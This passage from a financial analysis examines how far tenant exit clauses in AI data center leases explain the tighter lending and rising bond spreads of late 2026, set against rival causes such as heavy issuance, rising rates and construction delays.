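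The counterargument is that somebody has to bear the risk, and these companies can bear it far better than a project company with one building. This argument is convincing for Google. Paying the full $75.7 billion it has signed or promised, spread evenly over ten years, would cost about $7.6 billion a year, and its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Termination fees could make some of the payments due sooner, but Google would get buildings it could use. Chicago Booth also considers the conventional debts of the five largest cloud companies manageable, but warns that they are only part of the financing system.

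The argument is weaker for other backers. Oracle was already spending more cash than it brought in, and a CoreWeave guarantee is worth most to lenders when CoreWeave's customers are paying. Nvidia is much richer than either, but $250 billion is a lot to promise for one unprofitable tenant, and a slump that left OpenAI unable to pay would also reduce Nvidia's income. Replacing a neocloud's credit with Google's makes each loan safer, but a lender still has to count how many of its loans rely on Google.

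## How far exit clauses explain the tighter lending of late 2026

Exit clauses probably explain why lenders turned down some deals in the autumn of 2026 and bargained harder over others, but they are a poor explanation for most of the rise in borrowing costs. Investors had begun asking for better terms before Oracle's notice became public, and they later sold off corporate bonds that have no tenant exit clause.

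### Discounts before Oracle's notice

In mid-August, Zenith Arc, a developer backed by Fluidstack and the investment firm Coatue, sold bonds to build a data center for the trading company Jane Street. Investors paid 99.5 cents for each dollar the developer must repay. 董 reports that once the bonds began trading, their yield rose above that of older bonds with the same rating.

CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data center for Meta, had to concede more to investors. It sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with a coupon (yearly interest on face value) of 7.875 percent, and agreed to repay some of the principal in installments. The discount cost it $34.5 million. If the bonds ran for five years and all the principal were repaid at the end, the discount would raise investors' yield to about 8.25 percent. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of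 AI Debt Markets* described the terms as "big concessions" and the deal as a clear sign that financing was getting harder. CleanSpark probably sold the bonds in September, though neither account gives the day.

By Morgan Stanley's count, all four high-yield (junk-rated) data center bonds since July sold at some kind of discount, compared with three of the previous ten. If discounts had fallen at random among the 14 deals, there would be about a 3.5 percent chance that all four recent deals had one. So investors had very likely become more demanding, and they had started by August.

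As early as August 5, Colliander reported that Wall Street lenders were increasingly unwilling to keep AI infrastructure debt on their books. The banks that lent to Project Jupiter had always planned to sell much of the loan to other investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). By September 2026 those sales had stalled. 金融界's *甲骨文180亿美元银团贷款分销停滞，贷款报价跌至面值九折* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the banks were left with more Oracle-related debt than they had intended to hold.

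On September 18, six days before Bloomberg reported the notice, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the Jupiter loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending*, also said the loans had slid into stressed territory. These quotes don't prove that anybody bought at those prices. But a buyer who paid 90 cents, collected 7 percent interest and got the full dollar back after three years would earn about 11 percent a year, which is a junk-bond return.

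Fear of cancellation doesn't explain that discount well, because Oracle reportedly can't cancel the Jupiter lease. Accounts at the time attributed the discount to local opposition to the site and Oracle's growing debts. S&P had downgraded Oracle in July, leaving it one step above junk. Some banks may have learned of the notice before the public did, but none of these accounts mentions it.

Two other signs of caution came before the news. On September 22, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described buyers of highly rated bonds as bidding eagerly for the debt of banks and industrial companies but being cautious about AI-related borrowers. The summer's steep fall in AI debt issuance was also almost complete when the notice became public, with only four working days left in September.

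### The market reaction on September 24

The market's reaction on the day of the news is the closest thing to a test of how investors price these clauses. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose. Spreads, the extra yield investors want over a safe government bond, also widened on notes financing data centers that Oracle would lease, then narrowed somewhat by the end of the day, as Peck reports. Investors evidently cared about the notice, but the partial recovery makes it hard to call this a lasting change in what they charged.

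It's less clear what they were reacting to. The notice meant that Oracle, a large tenant, might pay rent later, but also that a very large site might open late. If they had worried only about Oracle's freedom under its lease, Oracle's own creditors should have felt slightly safer, because postponing rent saves Oracle money. Instead, insurance on Oracle's debt became more expensive, which looks more like worry about Oracle's finances than about the wording of leases.

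Peck also gives a price of 77 cents on the dollar for Oracle's bonds due in 2055. This low price is only weak evidence of the notice's effect, because bonds with almost 30 years to run lose a lot of value whenever interest rates rise, whatever the borrower does.

### Rising yields from October to December

The next shock came in mid-October, when CoreWeave's shares lost almost 25 percent in a week and the yield on one of its unsecured bonds rose above 15 percent, according to Parekh. Bond investors were pricing in a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave, which had $72 billion of liabilities, would fail to meet its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the moves irrational, and the shares recovered some ground after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company.

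Other neoclouds also had to pay more. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs offered a larger discount and higher interest to sell a $5 billion loan for Volta Infrastructure Holdings, which brought the loan's yield above 11 percent. At least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets had yields of 10 percent or more, according to the October article on JRJ. A developer that needs a 12 percent return on a project has almost no reason to build it at those rates.

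Yields rose even on top-rated data center bonds, from less than 5 percent at the start of 2026 to nearly 7 percent on similar bonds by October. Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, said such bonds become much harder to issue when borrowing costs approach 8 percent. Sales of data center bonds backed by rent or mortgages had reached about $22 billion for the year, barely level with the year before, although developers needed far more money.

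In early November, banking and credit sources told Reuters that some lenders were reluctant to finance even deals backed by Google or Anthropic. Exit clauses could explain some of this reluctance, because Google's guarantee of the rent doesn't help a lender if the tenant leaves lawfully. However, two of the sources said the change had come in the past few days, around a Thursday on which the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value. The leases presumably didn't change in those few days, so exit clauses probably don't explain the timing.

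By December, the differences between borrowers had become very large. Reuters analyzed 110 AI-related bonds due between 2029 and 2033. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) reports the results, and CFi.CN's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026) reports those for neoclouds.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months | What exit rights mean for these bondholders |
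|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and other neoclouds | 5.57 percentage points | Customers may leave while the neocloud still owes rent |
| Oracle | 1.78 points | Oracle can gain from its own rights as a tenant, but lose if OpenAI leaves |
| Data center projects | 1.18 points | The only tenant may leave |
| Chip makers | 0.30 points | Mostly indirect, through guarantees and lost sales |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points | Mostly helpful, because these companies can leave |

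Exit clauses explain the bottom of the table quite well. Spreads barely moved for the four companies most likely to hold exit rights, but widened much more for the projects that depend on tenants. Oracle is an exception, because it is one of the industry's biggest tenants and yet its bonds did worse than those of the data center projects. This was attributed to Oracle's debt, which is far larger than the cash it generates. Fear of borrowers running out of money would produce much the same ranking across the whole table, even if lenders ignored exit clauses.

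### What lenders said about the clauses

Few people tied their decisions directly to the clauses. The October article on JRJ calls growing concern about cancellation rights and other exit terms a key reason for the harder market, and says Oracle's notice made it worse. This is the strongest published statement on the subject, and it rests on more than 30 interviews. But it is a reporter's summary, and it doesn't say how many people raised the clauses or how they ranked them against other problems.

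The hedge fund that refused a deal over a three-month exit is better evidence in one respect, because the clause decided the outcome. The banker told The Information that Oracle's notice might lead banks to seek stronger protection, but this was a prediction of what others would do. Reuters' sources said that lenders were checking when customers could reduce or end their commitments, and also stress-testing cash flow for a downturn.

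In 2026, lenders seem to have decided that tenants were more likely to use their exit rights. The evidence above does not show that the clauses themselves had become harsher, and lenders had accepted such terms during the boom. CoreWeave's right to leave the Ellendale buildings without a fee dates from May 2025, and TeraWulf's bondholders accepted a 180-day exit later that year, when investors were eager to lend.

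Anthropic can walk away from a $45 billion deal with Nscale, a British neocloud, if a major project in West Virginia runs late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, compared with nearly 500,000 planned, so investors could easily see how a delay might let Anthropic leave. In October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out as the anchor customer for Nscale's first British data center, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. Nscale said that its relationship with Microsoft was unchanged.

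Nscale's planned share sale ran into trouble, as did those of two other AI infrastructure companies. Anthropic's exit right could well have put investors off, but so could the unbuilt sites or Nscale's reliance on Microsoft and Anthropic for about 85 percent of its contracts.

Some cautious lenders didn't mention exit rights at all. Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of the investment firm Oaktree, listed changing technology, construction delays, permits and power supply as his concerns about data center deals. The last three can make a site late, which gives many tenants the right to leave, so he may have had exits in mind too, but his remarks aren't good evidence that exit clauses worried him.

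### Too much debt and higher interest rates

The simplest rival explanation is the amount AI companies were trying to borrow. AI-related debt issuance passed $500 billion for the year, according to CFi.CN. Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies alone to issue $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in fiscal 2026. An investor who knows that more bonds are coming next month can wait for a better price. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management complained about this in October, asking who would want to buy first when a new bond was likely to fall below its issue price.

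Large volumes also explain why spreads widened on the largest cloud companies' own bonds. According to Bank of America, the spread on their ten-year bonds widened by about 0.5 percentage points during 2026, compared with roughly 0.2 points for high-quality industrial companies with no link to AI. Exit clauses can't explain this widening, because the cloud companies owe the money themselves and no data center tenant can cancel the payments.

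Treasury yields rose too. The average yield on highly rated technology bonds went up by about 1.4 percentage points in a year. If 0.5 points of that came from wider spreads, the other 0.9 or so came from higher government bond yields. That would account for close to half of the two-point rise in yields on top-rated data center bonds. The comparison is rough because the bonds and the periods differ, but it leaves only about one point for all causes specific to data centers combined. The causes also overlap. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has said that heavy technology borrowing was helping to push Treasury yields up.

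Higher interest rates hurt data center owners badly because long leases often fix their rent. The developer of the hypothetical 200-megawatt campus can pay lenders $200 million a year. Over 15 years, that would repay a loan of about $2.08 billion at 5 percent, but only $1.82 billion at 7 percent. The developer would have to find another $260 million even though the terms of the lease were the same.

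### Full loan books

Banks and insurers near their limits would have lent less whatever the leases' exit terms. Chris Poggi, a finance partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that debt investors' books were full after a year of "unbridled enthusiasm". The unsold Jupiter debt made this worse, because a bank that can't sell an old loan has less room for a new one. Carlyle had turned down several recent deals, saying it wanted to keep its portfolio varied.

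In early November, an unidentified seller put about a dozen data center loans worth $500 million up for auction, including a piece linked to the site of Oracle's notice (Ehsan, 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*). Because the seller was offering eleven or so other loans at the same time, it seems more likely that it was cutting back on data centers in general than that it was worried about the New Mexico lease.

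Lenders also tightened contracts for reasons unrelated to tenants leaving. Citi and JPMorgan added terms on American chip export rules to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which Bain owns, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). So a report that banks are demanding stricter terms isn't, by itself, evidence that exit clauses are the reason.

### Construction delays and doubts about AI revenue

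The other explanations for the tighter lending are harder to separate from the exit clauses. The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large American data center projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, during 2026. Analysts at Bernstein thought only about 35 percent of the planned pipeline was credible.

An exit right makes any rise in the chance of a delay more expensive for lenders, because if the tenant can cancel over a late site, they can lose the whole lease as well as months of interest. CleanSpark's investors faced this kind of risk because the building was unfinished, even though the tenant was excellent, but nobody has published the exit terms in that lease.

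Doubts about revenue have a similar effect. The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn no more than $3.6 trillion from it in that time. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, as Ma reports. If demand disappoints, customers will have more reason to use any exit rights they have, and those without exit rights will be more likely to default. A lender could reasonably charge more for both risks without being able to say how much of the increase was due to each.

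The December figures still allow a rough upper limit on the effect of exit clauses. Spreads on data center projects rose by about one percentage point more than those of the four strongest cloud companies. In the $8 billion example used earlier, a tenant's departure cost the lenders 35 percent of the loan. If exit clauses caused the whole extra point, it would compensate lenders for a rise of about three percentage points in the yearly chance of departure, for example from 2 percent to 5 percent. That would be a large revision for three months in which the best-known event was a tenant's request to delay payment. Construction risk and full loan books must also explain part of the increase, so I estimate that exit clauses added a few tenths of a point on a typical project, and more where the site is late and the tenant can leave without paying.

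### Borrowers who could still raise money

Lending had not stopped. Around the start of October, 董 wrote that no major deal had been withdrawn and that banks had not abandoned any loan sale because of weak prices. Connor Minnaar, a bond manager at Manulife, said developers were making concessions as they raced to get capacity running, and leaving worries about the cost for later. That had changed a little by the end of the month, after Nebius dropped its plan for a high-yield bond and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead.

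The biggest companies could still borrow with little difficulty. SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft raised $25 billion, and Oracle, despite its troubles, announced plans on November 2 to raise $20 billion from shares and bonds. Bank of America's analysts thought there was still plenty of capital for highly rated companies and for projects that suppliers had agreed to support. Within days, some lenders told Reuters' sources that capital was not plentiful for the supported projects. SpaceX's chip lease with the Apollo-managed company followed in December.

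Good buildings could get loans too. In November Citibank and Wells Fargo lent $513 million toward Blue Owl's $780 million purchase of a 54-megawatt data center in northern Virginia (Cornfield, 2026, *Blue Owl Acquires Northern Virginia Data Center for $780M*). Amazon leases the newly built site, and Blue Owl was preparing to finance it through mortgage bonds (Coen, 2026, *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal*).

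Once a building is finished, the tenant usually can no longer cancel because of late delivery, which is the exit right that most worries lenders. The appeal of this loan therefore fits the idea that lenders were avoiding exit clauses. But the loan also covered only 66 percent of the price, and the building was in the country's best-known data center market and had one of the world's strongest tenants, so lenders who didn't care about exit clauses would have liked it just as much.

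### How to measure the effect of a clause

A proper test would compare loans with the same customer and date but different exit terms. Ideally, the loans would also match in developer, stage of construction, length and place in the repayment order. Lenders have always charged something for an exit right, so the test would also need prices from before and after the market turned to show how much more they charged by late 2026.

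Suppose two such loans pay for unfinished sites leased to the same tenant. One lease lets the tenant exit after 180 days of delay, and the other has no exit clause.

| | Yield in August | Yield in October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant can leave after 180 days | 7.5% | 9.0% | 1.5 points |
| Tenant can't leave | 7.2% | 8.3% | 1.1 points |

In this invented case, the clause accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.5-point increase, or a little over a quarter. The comparison excludes everything that affected both loans, such as Treasury yields and worries about the tenant.

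Real pairs of deals that differ mainly in their exit terms are hard to find because the leases are private, and companies often redact the dates and fees in the few they publish. Several groups of investors have lent against Meta leases, but the Hyperion and El Paso deals are near copies of each other, so they offer no contrast in exit terms. CleanSpark's bond differs from both in its developer and credit rating.

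The available prices would also be biased, in two opposite directions. A deal that a lender refuses never gets a yield, so the data would omit the worst clauses, including the one the hedge fund rejected, and understate how much exit rights add to borrowing costs. But weak developers probably have to accept harsher clauses, and lenders would charge them more anyway, so the data could overstate the effect of the clauses themselves.

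A change to an existing lease might give a clearer answer. If a tenant agreed to extend its long-stop date by six months while the bonds were trading, the price change that day would reflect the value of the extra time, unless investors took the extension to mean the site was running late. Large banks and rating agencies are better placed than outsiders to answer the question, because they read many of these leases in full and could compare the terms with the yields in their files.
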